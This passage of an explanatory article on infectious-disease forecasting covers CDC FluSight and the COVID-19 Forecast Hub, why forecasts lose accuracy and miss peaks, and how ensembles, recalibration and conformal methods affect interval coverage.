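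The agency's scientists then remade the season's forecasts with every possible combination of three models. The forecasts they had issued were 47% better than these combinations at predicting national influenza counts, but 22% worse on average at predicting the direction of change. For COVID-19, the issued forecasts were worse on both measures. The comparison favors the remade forecasts, which used revised data and the end-of-season versions of the models. Even so, the influenza result shows that the best forecast of patient numbers may not be the best forecast of whether they are about to rise. A bed manager and a national official deciding whether to issue a public warning might reasonably prefer different models.

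*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), the longest comparison, analyzed ten seasons between 2014–15 and 2024–25 and found that neither machine learning nor any other type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning models when the target was influenza-like illness. Since the target changed to hospital admissions, no type has been consistently ahead. CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year.

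Individual machine-learning systems have done very well since 2020. UMass-flusion, the only model that beat the ensemble in 2023–24, combined boosted trees with a simpler statistical model and was trained on several kinds of influenza data. But comparisons between types of model use loose labels. In its evaluation of that season, CDC counted a model as having an AI or machine-learning component if the team's description included terms such as "neural", "random forest" or "Bayesian". Many traditional statistical and mechanistic models use Bayesian methods, so the label includes many models that few people would call AI.

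Hines and colleagues found a clearer tendency for teams with more years of participation to forecast more accurately, and the association was statistically significant in four seasons. Some of this may be because teams with poor results drop out. Even so, for an official choosing among unfamiliar models, several winters of submitted forecasts are probably a better guide than the type of model.

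## Why do forecasts lose value within weeks and miss turning points?

Even experienced teams forecast much less accurately four weeks ahead than one. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so a small error in the assumed growth compounds. Suppose a state has 1,000 cases this week, and cases are growing by a factor of 1.5 a week while the model assumes 1.3. Next week the state has 1,500 cases instead of the predicted 1,300, so the true number is 15% above the forecast. After two weeks it is 33% above. After four weeks it is 77% above, with 5,063 cases instead of 2,856. If $g$ is the true weekly growth factor and $\hat g$ is the model's estimate, the ratio of the outcome to the forecast after $h$ weeks is

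$$\left(\frac{g}{\hat g}\right)^h$$

An error of this size is easy to make early in a wave, when counts are small. In September 2026 influenza began to rise unusually early in the Pacific states. In *Second look at flu*, the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers (2026) pointed out that California, Nevada, Arizona and Hawaii together had only 241 positive tests in the latest week, compared with about 2,500 in a peak-season week. Chance alone can move a count of 241 by about 13% in either direction, which is nearly the whole difference between growth of 1.3 and growth of 1.5. It can move a count of 2,500 by only about 4%.

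An epidemic's growth rate also changes after the forecast comes out. A change in the first week affects all four weeks of a four-week forecast, while a change in the second week affects the last three. If the growth rate shifts by a random amount every week, the typical error after four weeks, measured on the log scale, is about five and a half times the error after one week. It would be four times as large if the error in the growth rate were constant.

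Some diseases pass from person to person faster than others. CDC assumes that people with COVID-19 infect others an average of 2.9 days after becoming infected themselves, compared with 3.5 days for influenza and 8.4 days for RSV. Four weeks therefore contain almost ten rounds of COVID-19 transmission and eight of influenza, but little more than three of RSV. Other things being equal, when a virus starts to spread more or less easily, an RSV forecast should become inaccurate more slowly than a COVID-19 or influenza forecast.

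### Why models miss peaks

The errors are largest when growth stops. A model that extends growth of 40% a week predicts that admissions in two weeks will be 1.96 times the current number. If growth has stopped, the forecast is almost double the true number. If admissions have begun to fall by 20% a week, it is about three times the true number.

Predicting a peak every week would not help, because in a wave that grows for eight weeks, a forecaster who always expects a higher number next week is right seven times and wrong once. The median forecast should therefore keep rising until there is good evidence of a turn, and the lower quantiles should show the chance of an earlier peak. A median ensemble is also slow to predict a turn, because its central forecast turns down only when about half of its models do.

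Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, tried to build the peak into models that merely extend trends. They borrowed from the mechanistic models the idea that an epidemic uses up the people it can infect. If $\hat y_k$ is the original forecast for week $k$, the corrected one is

$$\tilde y_k = \hat y_k\, e^{-\theta(\hat y_1+\cdots+\hat y_k)}$$

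The correction reduces each forecast more as the original model's running total of predicted patients grows. With $\theta$ at 0.0001, for example, weekly forecasts of 1,400, 1,960, 2,744 and 3,842 become 1,217, 1,401, 1,490 and 1,421, so the corrected forecast peaks in the third week. The program chooses the $\theta$ that would have worked best on past forecasts.

When Gibson and colleagues applied the correction retrospectively to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, accuracy improved by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. For three simple statistical models of COVID-19 admissions, the improvement averaged 10% overall and 21% during the first Omicron wave. Almost all of the benefit came at the longer horizons. But the program cannot estimate $\theta$ until growth slows. In a simulated epidemic, $\theta$ stayed at zero for most of the first rise, so the correction had no effect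 during that time. It would be of little use before the first peak of a new disease, and it cannot predict when a wave will start.

Models can also predict a downturn too early. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that many models in a real-time forecasting system predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For hospitalizations with severe acute respiratory infections, they predicted the downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February. Adjusting these forecasts downward would probably have made them worse. The forecasts were still well calibrated overall, and most models beat simple benchmarks, so forecasts can score well on average and still misdate a peak by two or three weeks.

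### What changes an epidemic's direction

A new variant can start a wave while total cases are still falling. Suppose 980 of this week's 1,000 cases are of an old variant, which shrinks by 10% a week, and 20 are of a new one, which grows by 80% a week. Total cases fall to 918, 859 and 831 over the next three weeks, then rise to 853, 957 and 1,201. A model given only the totals gets no data showing a rise until the fourth week, although the new variant has been growing at the same rate all along.

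Genetic sequencing can reveal a new variant sooner, but that solves only part of the problem. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues, who included the leaders of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, reviewed the Hub's record in September 2021. They found that Karlen-pypm, a mechanistic model that used data on circulating variants, had predicted rises in cases fairly accurately but often predicted far too many cases near the peak.

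When a wave peaks depends partly on how many people are already immune, which nobody observes directly. Early case counts can grow at the same rate in two cities, with each infected person infecting 1.25 others, even if 80% of people can still catch the disease in the first city and only 40% can in the second. This happens if people in the second city have enough extra contact with each other to offset their higher immunity. If behavior stays the same, each wave peaks once a fifth of the susceptible people have been infected, which is 16% of the first city's population but only 8% of the second's.

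Behavior changes faster than immunity. If people cut their contacts by 10%, each person with influenza infects about 10% fewer others. Influenza goes through about two rounds of infection a week, so cases that were multiplying by 1.4 each week now multiply by about 1.13. A forecast that assumed 1.4 is about 50% too high after two weeks. Closing schools or restricting gatherings slows growth in the same way. Forecasters may know the date of a new policy, but they have to guess how far people will comply.

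Forecasters would have to guess even more to allow for people's reaction to the forecast itself. The size of that reaction depends on how many people see and believe the forecast. If forecasters lower their numbers because they expect people to be careful, fewer people may be careful as a result. A forecast that was too high because people acted on it gets the same bad score as one that was too high because the model was poor.

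Holidays affect transmission because schools close and families gather, and they distort the data because doctors' offices shut and reports arrive late. The low counts over Christmas and the rebound in January can look like turning points even when transmission has hardly changed. In the German system, some models' nowcasts were too high in early January because of Christmas effects.

Reich and colleagues found that adding indicators from digital surveillance made case forecasts modestly more accurate, mostly while cases were stable. The improvement often disappeared when cases rose quickly.

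### Why models trained on earlier waves adapt slowly

Machine-learning models learn from past weeks, so they take time to adapt when an epidemic starts to behave differently. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting*, compared how quickly ARIMA, a random forest and XGBoost adapted to changes in Ontario's epidemic, using 190 weekly COVID-19 case counts from January 2020 to October 2023. ARIMA is a traditional statistical method that predicts from the latest counts and its own latest errors. A random forest averages many decision trees built from random samples of the past weeks. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

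The researchers identified peaks and troughs in the series, then refitted the models with one to four more weeks of data after each one. ARIMA's error fell quickly as the new weeks came in, while the random forest and XGBoost adapted more gradually. The tree-based models had the advantage at longer horizons, and ARIMA's error rose more steeply than theirs between one and six weeks ahead.

The way the models work probably explains both results. ARIMA starts from the latest numbers, so a single new count can shift its whole forecast. This helps just after a turn, but ARIMA may also project a brief fluctuation six weeks ahead. For a tree-based model, a new week is only one of perhaps a hundred training examples, most of them from before the turn.

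Training on older data could make forecasts less accurate. For a two-week forecast at the end of the study, Zou and colleagues found that ARIMA and XGBoost were both more accurate when trained only on data from March 2022 onward. Adding data from the preceding year made XGBoost much worse, probably because transmission, testing and policy had been different then. This is a problem for machine-learning teams because their models need many examples, and the older ones may no longer apply.

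Zou and colleagues also combined the three models, with weights that depended on the horizon and on how much data had arrived since the turning point. The combination had the lowest error at every horizon, but they have not yet compared it with a simple average of the three.

These results come from one retrospective series, for one disease in one province, and the researchers chose the turning points with hindsight. They tested single-number forecasts, not prediction intervals, and rescaled the errors, so the results show which model did better but not by how many cases. The test of adaptation began after each turn was already in the data, so even ARIMA, which responded quickly, did not predict the turns. The study illustrates the trade-off between adapting fast and staying stable reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for choosing ARIMA over XGBoost somewhere else.

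Influenza models can learn the usual timing of the rise in admissions from earlier winters, which helps in a typical season but causes a similar problem when a season comes early. Rivers's *Outbreak Outlook* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026, emergency department visits for influenza were about six weeks ahead of the previous year. In the West and the South, they made up 1.0% of all visits, compared with 0.3% or less in the same week of 2025. In late November, *The CDC stays quiet on flu* (Goodman, 2026) reported that the early season had caught many Americans unvaccinated. The early start also surprised human experts. Rivers had judged an early season unlikely but reversed that judgment on September 27, after a reader pointed to the signs in the West.

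### How much usable lead time is left

An official needs enough time to act on a forecast as well as an accurate number. Take a forecast that reaches 14 days past its latest data. If reporting takes five days and moving staff to another hospital takes seven, two days of usable lead time remain:

$$14 - 5 - 7 = 2$$

A longer horizon leaves more time but makes the forecast less accurate. The table combines this calculation with the error from the start of this section, where cases grew by a factor of 1.5 a week and the model used 1.3. It allows seven days for moving staff. A negative number means the staff arrive too late.

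| Days past the latest data | True number above forecast | Usable days, 5-day reporting lag | Usable days, 9-day reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15% | −5 | −9 |
| 14 | 33% | 2 | −2 |
| 21 | 54% | 9 | 5 |
| 28 | 77% | 16 | 12 |

A nine-day lag is realistic. CDC published its influenza report for the week ending September 26, 2026, after six days, but the report for the week ending November 21 took nine days and came out on the Monday after Thanksgiving. If officials would otherwise have two days to act on a forecast, those three extra days leave them none. A hub forecast labeled "two weeks ahead" predicts a week that begins 15 days after the data end, so if the data arrive after five days and the response takes seven, three days remain before that week starts.

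Flu activity can change a lot during the lag. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) shows that the number of states with high or very high levels of flu-like illness rose from 17 to 30 in one week in late November 2026. An official using the previous week's map would have missed 13 of them. The lag can also be longer. Axios' *Walgreens launches expanded flu, COVID tracker* (2025) reported in early November 2025 that CDC had not updated its public influenza and COVID-19 trackers since before the government shutdown. For anyone relying on those trackers, the lag was already longer than every horizon in the table.

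Waiting for confirmation also uses up time. An official who wants one more weekly count before believing that admissions have turned must wait seven days, which is more time than a 14-day forecast leaves to spare. Responding faster adds usable time, even if the forecast doesn't improve. A hospital system that can move staff in three days instead of seven has six usable days instead of two.

### Why the hub cut its case forecasts to one week

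In September 2021 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub shortened its case forecasts, giving up lead time for accuracy. Its ensemble had predicted cases up to four weeks ahead since July 2020, partly because CDC's influenza forecasts had used that range. The hub reduced this to two weeks on September 6 and to one week by September 27. It also limited forecasts of hospital admissions to 14 days but kept death forecasts at four weeks.

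Reich and colleagues said that longer-range forecasts of cases and hospital admissions had repeatedly failed for several weeks at a time, often when cases were changing fast and the forecasts would have been most useful. The ensemble still beat the baseline on average at every horizon. Its death forecasts nearly always did better than the baseline, but its case forecasts did worse in several weeks of the Delta wave.

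The hub's leaders avoided judging the forecasts by a few surprising weeks. Epidemics in different states tend to rise and fall together, so even a good forecaster will occasionally miss in most states at once. Several bad weeks in a row, in more than one wave, are much harder to explain by chance. The hub had set no criterion beforehand. After looking at the results, its leaders settled on an informal rule that a published forecast's 95% intervals should never contain less than half of the outcomes for more than three consecutive weeks. Nearly all of the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule.

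The hub chose this rule after seeing the results, so critics could object that it was made to fit them. The rule was also lenient. A forecast could miss in most states for three weeks and still pass, and three weeks can be most of the time a hospital has to prepare for a surge, so it is hard to argue that the hub was too strict.

Weighting the models by past performance, another possible remedy, had brought only modest gains. Widening the intervals (discussed in a later section) might have made them too wide to use. Longer forecasts could also look accurate for months and then fail for weeks, so good scores during a quiet period would not have been enough to bring them back. Reich and colleagues wanted to see good forecasts through both the rise and the fall of another wave.

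The decision left officials with little warning. As the table shows, a forecast that reaches only seven days past its data leaves no time for a response that takes seven days, though it can still help officials understand the current situation. The hub kept collecting the longer forecasts for research. CDC had its own criteria and in some weeks might still publish case forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

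### CDC's October 2026 site

Five years later, news reports credited CDC with a much longer warning. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reported that a forecasting website CDC launched in early October could "identify" outbreak peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at the state level and up to a week and a half earlier in communities. The headline used "predict" instead of "identify". Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*, repeated the figures and linked to the site.

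The link leads to CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*, first published in August 2024. CDC added local estimates in June 2026, and the local map was already there on September 18. The site shows whether infections are growing or declining now. It does not forecast hospital admissions, and CDC warns that the trends indicate "direction only" and not the burden of disease.

The trend depends on a quantity called $R_t$, the average number of people whom each infectious person infects at time $t$. Infections grow when $R_t$ is above 1 and decline when it is below 1. CDC starts from daily emergency department visits and estimates how many recent visits hospitals have yet to report. It then projects visits for the next two weeks and shifts the whole series back by the average delay between infection and visit. The result is an estimate of infections per day, $I_t$, from which CDC calculates

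$$R_t = \frac{I_t}{\sum_s \omega(s)\, I_{t-s}}$$

Here $\omega(s)$ is the share of transmission that happens $s$ days after a person becomes infected. The denominator therefore adds up earlier infections, weighting each by how infectious that person is now.

This method can reveal a peak sooner than a chart of weekly counts, but it doesn't predict the peak. Suppose influenza infections in a state peak on January 5, 2027. CDC's figures imply an average delay of about five days from infection to an emergency visit, so visits peak around January 10. The weekly count first falls in the week ending January 23, which appears in a report around January 29. If the trend posted on January 15 is already "declining", CDC has identified the peak two weeks sooner, but still ten days after infections peaked. That would help a hospital decide when to release temporary nurses, but the hospital would need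 the information before the peak to decide whether to hire them.

The method includes a short forecast because people infected today will mostly reach emergency departments several days from now. Today's estimate therefore relies on projected visits, which are least dependable at a turning point. The model also assumes that the epidemic follows a smooth curve, which keeps small fluctuations from changing the trend but may delay recognition of a sudden turn.

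CDC's account of the method doesn't include a test of the claim about two to three weeks. It reports that the new model predicted emergency visits one week ahead at least as well as the previous one in a retrospective comparison for the 2024–25 season, but the comparison didn't measure how early the model detects peaks. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* describes an earlier test with the New Mexico health department, in which the trend categories gave an early indication of rising COVID-19 transmission in 2024. For falling transmission, CDC calls them a "confirmatory indicator", because visits were already decreasing. Although that test used the previous model, its results better support using the site as an early sign of rises than as an early sign of peaks.

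Officials also need to know what the trend labels mean. CDC calls a trend "growing" if the probability of growth is above 90% and "likely growing" if it is between 75% and 90%. "Not changing" covers everything from 25% to 75%, so it often means that the direction of the trend is uncertain. In October 2026, Halliburton reported a probability of influenza growth above 99% for Missouri as a whole, while a group of counties in the middle of the state was labeled "not changing" with a 58% probability of growth. A county official who read that label as "stable" would have missed that influenza was slightly more likely to be growing than not.

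### A season outlook made in August

CDC's season outlook gives months of warning by predicting much less detail. CDC bases this general assessment of the coming winter on expert judgment, past seasons and scenario models. The outlook for 2025–26 came out in August 2025, more than four months before combined hospitalizations peaked. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares that outlook with what happened. The rates in the table are weekly hospitalizations per 100,000 people.

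| Expectation in August 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Combined peak within 20% of the previous season's 19.5 | 16.6, or 15% lower |
| Influenza season of moderate severity | Moderate |
| COVID-19 peak similar to the previous season's 4.2, or higher | 2.0, or 52% lower |
| COVID-19 peak around January 10, the median in the scenario models | Week ending January 3 |
| RSV peak within 20% of the previous season's 3.9 | 3.0, or 23% lower |

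CDC correctly predicted the combined peak, the severity of influenza and the timing of COVID-19, but it was badly wrong about the height of the COVID-19 peak. Less than a month before that peak, its December update still expected one similar to the previous season's. CDC describes the RSV result as about 20% lower and consistent with the outlook, but by the published rates it was just outside the range. RSV also peaked in late February, much later than usual. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus, in *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025), had likewise expected all three diseases to peak in early January.

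The combined forecast was easy to get right. A range of 20% either way runs from 15.6 to 23.4, and COVID-19 made up only 2.0 of the 16.6 at the peak. If COVID-19 had matched the previous season's 4.2 that week, the total would have been 18.8, which is also within the range. The outlook could therefore be accurate about total demand even if it was wrong about COVID-19. That is good enough for a hospital that uses the same beds and nurses for all three diseases, but not for someone ordering COVID-19 drugs.

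The scenario models overestimated the COVID-19 peak even though CDC had modeled one scenario with a variant that partly evades immunity and one without. No such variant had become common by early May 2026, so an unexpected variant does not explain the error. One possible reason is that the summer wave left more people immune. It peaked at 2.6 hospitalizations per 100,000 in the week ending September 6, after CDC had published the outlook. CDC also suggests milder illness and reduced testing or reporting, but the evaluation cannot show which of these mattered most.

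## Why are the stated ranges too narrow, and can they be corrected?

A forecast that misses a turning point can still help an official if its prediction interval includes the turn, but most intervals for US cases during the large COVID-19 waves did not. Several corrections now bring average coverage close to the stated probability, but there is much less evidence that they help in the first weeks of a wave.

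### How models become overconfident

Many forecasting programs set the width of an interval from past errors or changes, so calm periods produce narrow intervals. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's baseline did this. It listed every past week-to-week change in a state's count, added the same changes with reversed signs, and took its quantiles from the list. If cases had never changed by more than 60 in a week, the interval for next week could not reach more than 60 above the latest count, and a wave that added 400 cases would be far outside it. After a first wave, the list contained some large changes, so the intervals stayed fairly wide even in quiet weeks. A program that learns only from the last few weeks drops those large changes after a quiet period,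 and its intervals become narrow again.

Errors also grow with the epidemic. A model that is typically off by 10% misses by 10 patients when there are 100 and by 200 when there are 2,000. If the program bases its intervals on errors counted in patients during a quiet month, the intervals will be much too narrow in a busy one.

Intervals that contain most past values can miss many of the values that soon follow. In a comparison of models on US COVID-19 data, *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) reports that an ARIMA model's 95% intervals contained 92% of the observed values in the fitting period but only 69% in the forecast period.

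Intervals from mechanistic models are also usually calculated as if the equations were right. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (Karami, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common procedure. The forecaster fits the equations to the data, adds random noise to the fitted curve to make many artificial datasets, refits the equations to each one and runs every version forward. The middle 95% of the predictions becomes the interval. Every version uses the same equations, so if they leave out waning immunity, none of the predictions will allow for it. More data can even make the overconfidence worse, because the refitted versions differ less and the interval narrows around a curve that may be wrong.

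The US comparison includes two S-shaped growth curves, Gompertz and Richards, which can each describe only one wave. Their 95% intervals contained 16% and 9% of the outcomes in the forecast period, respectively.

Models also tend to treat the latest data as exact. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* examined published estimates of $R_t$ for Germany. One set of 95% intervals, produced with a widely used program's default settings, contained only about 25% of the later settled estimates, and about 10% on days the publisher labeled "predicted". After a group at ETH Zurich changed its calculation in January 2021 to include more sources of uncertainty, its intervals contained a considerably larger share. These intervals were for $R_t$, not patient numbers, but a forecast that starts from too narrow an $R_t$ interval will also have too narrow a range.

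### Why agreement between teams is weak evidence

Twenty models that predict a decline can all be wrong for the same reason, because the teams mostly use the same case, hospital and death counts and often make the same assumptions. Only three of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated assumed that people's behavior would change during the forecast period.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured how similar the errors were across a selection of COVID-19 Forecast Hub models that forecast cases. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Many pairs had correlations above 0.95. When the researchers sorted the models into four groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.91.

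A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $N$ unbiased models each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

Averaging the 28 models, whose errors have a correlation of 0.60, cuts the typical error by only 22%, compared with 81% if their errors were unrelated. That is less than averaging two independent models would achieve, and adding a thousand more models would barely improve it.

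Shared methods probably explain only part of the correlation. An unforeseeable surge makes every forecast too low, however different the models are. Whatever the cause, officials can tell little from close agreement between the models about whether they are all about to be wrong.

### How combining models can hide disagreement

When models disagree, the usual way of combining their forecasts can hide the disagreement. Suppose one model gives a 95% interval of 800 to 1,000 admissions and another gives 1,400 to 1,600. An ensemble that averages their quantiles averages the two lower ends and the two upper ends, which gives 1,100 to 1,300, a range to which both models assign very little probability.

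The alternative is to pool the distributions, which means averaging the probabilities that the models give to each outcome. This amounts to tossing a coin to decide which model to believe. If both forecasts are bell-shaped, the pooled 95% interval runs from 816 to 1,584, or roughly 800 to 1,600. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the formula for the spread of a pooled forecast. With equal weights, it is

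$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \text{average of the models' variances} + \text{variance of the models' means}$$

The second term measures how much the models disagree. In the example, the standard deviation is 51 for each model and for the quantile average, but 304 for the pool. The pool is still an imperfect guide, because its single wide interval includes values from 1,100 to 1,300, which are unlikely under both models.

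The COVID-19 Forecast Hub averaged quantiles at first and switched to the median in July 2020. With only two models, the median and the average are the same. If a third model gives 850 to 1,050, the median ensemble gives the same range, and the model that predicted 1,400 to 1,600 has no visible effect. A pool of the three would still reach about 1,570.

Disagreement this large was common during the second COVID-19 wave in Germany and Poland. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that on almost every forecast date, some pairs of models had 95% intervals that overlapped barely or not at all.

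The median ensemble still scored well, largely because extreme forecasts were often mistakes. In February 2021, Ohio's data contained a large spike in deaths, and a week later the data provider spread those deaths over earlier weeks. Some models had treated the spike as real, and the forecasts for Ohio differed by several orders of magnitude. Ray and colleagues found that ensembles based on averages occasionally failed badly in such weeks, while the median was much more stable. A pool would also have been sensitive to these forecasts. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* points out that a pool also needs full distributions, which teams that submit only quantiles don't supply.

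Whether to pool depends on why the models disagree. Howerton and colleagues simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000 and combined four models that assumed different rates of transmission. When two of the models assumed lasting immunity and two assumed that it wanes, pooling forecast total cases better than quantile averaging for 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the height of the peak, which depended little on waning, quantile averaging was better 54% of the time. This rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, so their differences were just noise.

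If the outcome in the example is 1,200, the quantile average's 95% interval has an interval score of 200 and the pool's has a score of 768. If the outcome is 900, the quantile average scores 8,200 and the pool still scores 768. The pool therefore does better on average if one of the two disagreeing models is right more than about 7% of the time. When models split into two camps over a new variant, an official should look at each camp's forecast as well as the ensemble.

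### Recalibration on past errors

A forecaster can correct an overconfident model without knowing why it is overconfident. Suppose that in past seasons 2.5% of outcomes landed above the model's 0.99 quantile, when only 1% should have. The correction is to relabel that number as the 0.975 quantile, which moves the upper end of the 95% interval outward. In general, if $F(y)$ is the probability that the original forecast gave to outcomes up to $y$, and $G(p)$ is the share of past outcomes at or below the forecast's $p$ quantile, the corrected probability is

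$$F^*(y) = G(F(y))$$

In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2022), Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld applied this idea to 27 influenza models over nine seasons. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, recalibration made all but two of the models almost perfectly calibrated. On average, it improved a model's score about as much as shortening the forecast horizon by a week would have, but it improved the ensemble's score only as much as shortening the horizon by about two days.

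The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, but errors change with the phase of an epidemic. Rumack and colleagues note that some models predict too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low before the peak and too high after it. If a correction is trained on both phases together, the two biases partly cancel and it corrects neither. The researchers therefore trained each correction on forecasts from other seasons made within three weeks of the same calendar date.

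That works if the influenza season starts at its usual time. In an early season like that of 2026, a three-week window would use errors from a quieter part of earlier seasons. In the test, the researchers also corrected each season using all the others, including later ones that a health department would not yet have seen. The forecasts they tested were for the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, not hospital admissions.

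### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds the interval from a model's past errors without assuming that they follow any particular distribution. For example, it can take the last 19 errors and extend the interval above and below the next forecast by the size of the largest one. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, it has a 1-in-20 chance of being the largest, so the interval has a 95% chance of containing the outcome.

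The guarantee depends on that "if", an assumption statisticians call *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the errors carries no information. At the start of a wave the order matters a great deal, because the newest error is likely to be the largest.

Using only recent errors helps the interval adapt but leaves fewer errors to set its width. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) describes an early version of this approach that used each county's largest relative error from the past five days. Even if the errors were exchangeable, an interval based on five of them would contain the actual death count only 5/6 of the time, or about 83%.

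Newer results are encouraging, at least on average. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) tested conformal intervals for $R_t$ in a simulated influenza epidemic, at six stated probabilities from 50% to 95%. For the best version, the share of true values inside the intervals differed from the stated probability by an average of 4 percentage points. The average difference for a standard method was 42 points, and its 95% intervals contained 51% of the true values. On real influenza data, the average differences were 4 and 27 points, but the true values were unknown, so the researchers used end-of-season estimates instead.

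Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, developed a method that doesn't need exchangeability. It adds a correction $\theta$ to each quantile and changes it after every outcome:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(c_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the quantile's stated probability, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_t$ is 1 if the outcome was at or below the corrected quantile and 0 if it was above. With a step size of 100 deaths, the 0.975 quantile rises by 97.5 deaths when the outcome is above it and falls by 2.5 otherwise. One rise therefore balances 39 falls, and in the long run the outcome is at or below the quantile 97.5% of the time. A further adjustment keeps the quantiles in order, so that the 0.6 quantile is never below the 0.5 quantile.

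The researchers tested the method on weekly death forecasts from 15 COVID-19 Forecast Hub teams, in all 50 states. On average across the states, calibration improved for every team at every horizon and was usually nearly perfect afterward. The WIS stayed about the same or improved slightly, so the better coverage did not come from making the intervals uselessly wide.

The correction widens the interval only after a miss. Suppose the number of deaths jumps to 600 above the upper end of the interval and stays there, and the original model doesn't adapt. With a step of 100, the corrected interval will miss for seven weeks in a row. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the correction starts three weeks later than for forecasts one week ahead, because the program has to wait for the outcomes. Over two years, the intervals can contain exactly the stated share of outcomes even if they are too narrow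 as a wave begins and too wide after it ends.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak over the length of a pandemic. For 23 quantiles and 152 weeks, the longest record in the test, the theorem allows coverage to be off by 39 percentage points or more. The experiments are much better evidence for the method, but they were retrospective and used deaths, the easiest of the main targets to forecast.

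### Giving better models more weight

Trained ensembles, which weight models by past performance, can improve coverage if the better models also have more realistic intervals. In the influenza comparison by Frutos and colleagues, all six trained ensembles had better 95% coverage than the unweighted median for state admissions in each of three seasons. In 2024–25, their 95% intervals contained 93.4% to 94.9% of outcomes, compared with 91.4% for the median. In the national results for 2022–23, however, the trained ensembles had worse coverage, at 71% to 79%, compared with 81% for the median.

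Weighting models by their past accuracy works when the same models keep doing well. Ray and colleagues found that it improved US death forecasts in a prospective test, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted it for deaths in November 2021. It made case forecasts worse. During the Delta wave, Karlen-pypm gained weight because it alone had predicted the rapid rise, just as it began to overshoot the peak. Much the same happened with JHUAPL-Bucky during Omicron. Limiting any one model to about 20% or 30% of the weight would have considerably reduced the loss of accuracy, but tighter limits also slightly lowered the coverage of the 95% intervals. In Europe, the weighted ensembles did worse than the unweighted median for both cases and deaths.

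At the start of a season there is little to base the weights on. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) learned weights for a pooled ensemble of FluSight models in 2023–24. The weights started equal, stayed nearly equal for the first weeks, and differed more only as the season went on. This kind of weighting can therefore do little to improve forecasts of the season's first rise.

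### Widening near turning points, and what it costs

Forecasters could also deliberately widen their intervals when a turn seems likely, but there is little direct evidence for this. The closest test is Rumack and colleagues' calendar-based correction. For diseases without a regular season, they suggest training on whether cases are rising or falling, but warn that this may be hard in practice. The difficulty is that nobody knows for several weeks whether a peak has passed. Pooling would widen the interval automatically whenever the models disagreed, but it wouldn't help if they all missed the turn.

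Intervals can have good average coverage and still be too narrow at these times. Kennedy and colleagues found that in England in the winter of 2024–25, the 90% intervals for influenza usually contained more than 90% of outcomes, but coverage dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

Intervals can also be too wide all season. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports 50% intervals that contained 61% to 69% of outcomes, and 95% intervals that contained 98% to nearly 100%. A hospital that plans for the top of such a range will reserve more beds than the stated probability requires.

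The US comparison that included the ARIMA model shows how quickly the ranges can widen. The table gives the widths and WIS of several models relative to those of an ensemble whose weights adapted to recent performance.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards growth curve | 9% | 0.16 | 3.42 |
| Simple transmission model | 61% | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| ARIMA | 69% | 0.61 | 1.60 |
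| Adaptive ensemble | 96% | 1 | 1 |
| Holt's trend method | 100% | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Exponential growth | 100% | 5.80 | 2.48 |

The ensemble's intervals were almost three times as wide as the transmission model's, and its WIS was 21% lower (lower is better). The exponential growth model's intervals always contained the observed value, but they were nearly six times as wide as the ensemble's, and its WIS was about two and a half times as high. The risk of making intervals too wide is why Reich and colleagues were wary of recalibrating the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble in 2021.

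Near a peak, even a well-calibrated interval may be too wide to guide a decision. Suppose a state has 1,000 influenza admissions this week. If they keep growing by 40% a week, there will be 1,960 in two weeks, and if they start falling by 20% a week, there will be 640. A forecaster who knew that one of these would happen, and gave each at least a 5% chance, would have to publish a 95% interval of 640 to 1,960. The interval would be the same whether the chance of a fall was 10% or 90%. A hospital deciding whether to hire temporary nurses needs to know that chance, so the forecaster should publish it alongside the interval.

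## What do reporting delays and revised data do to a forecast?

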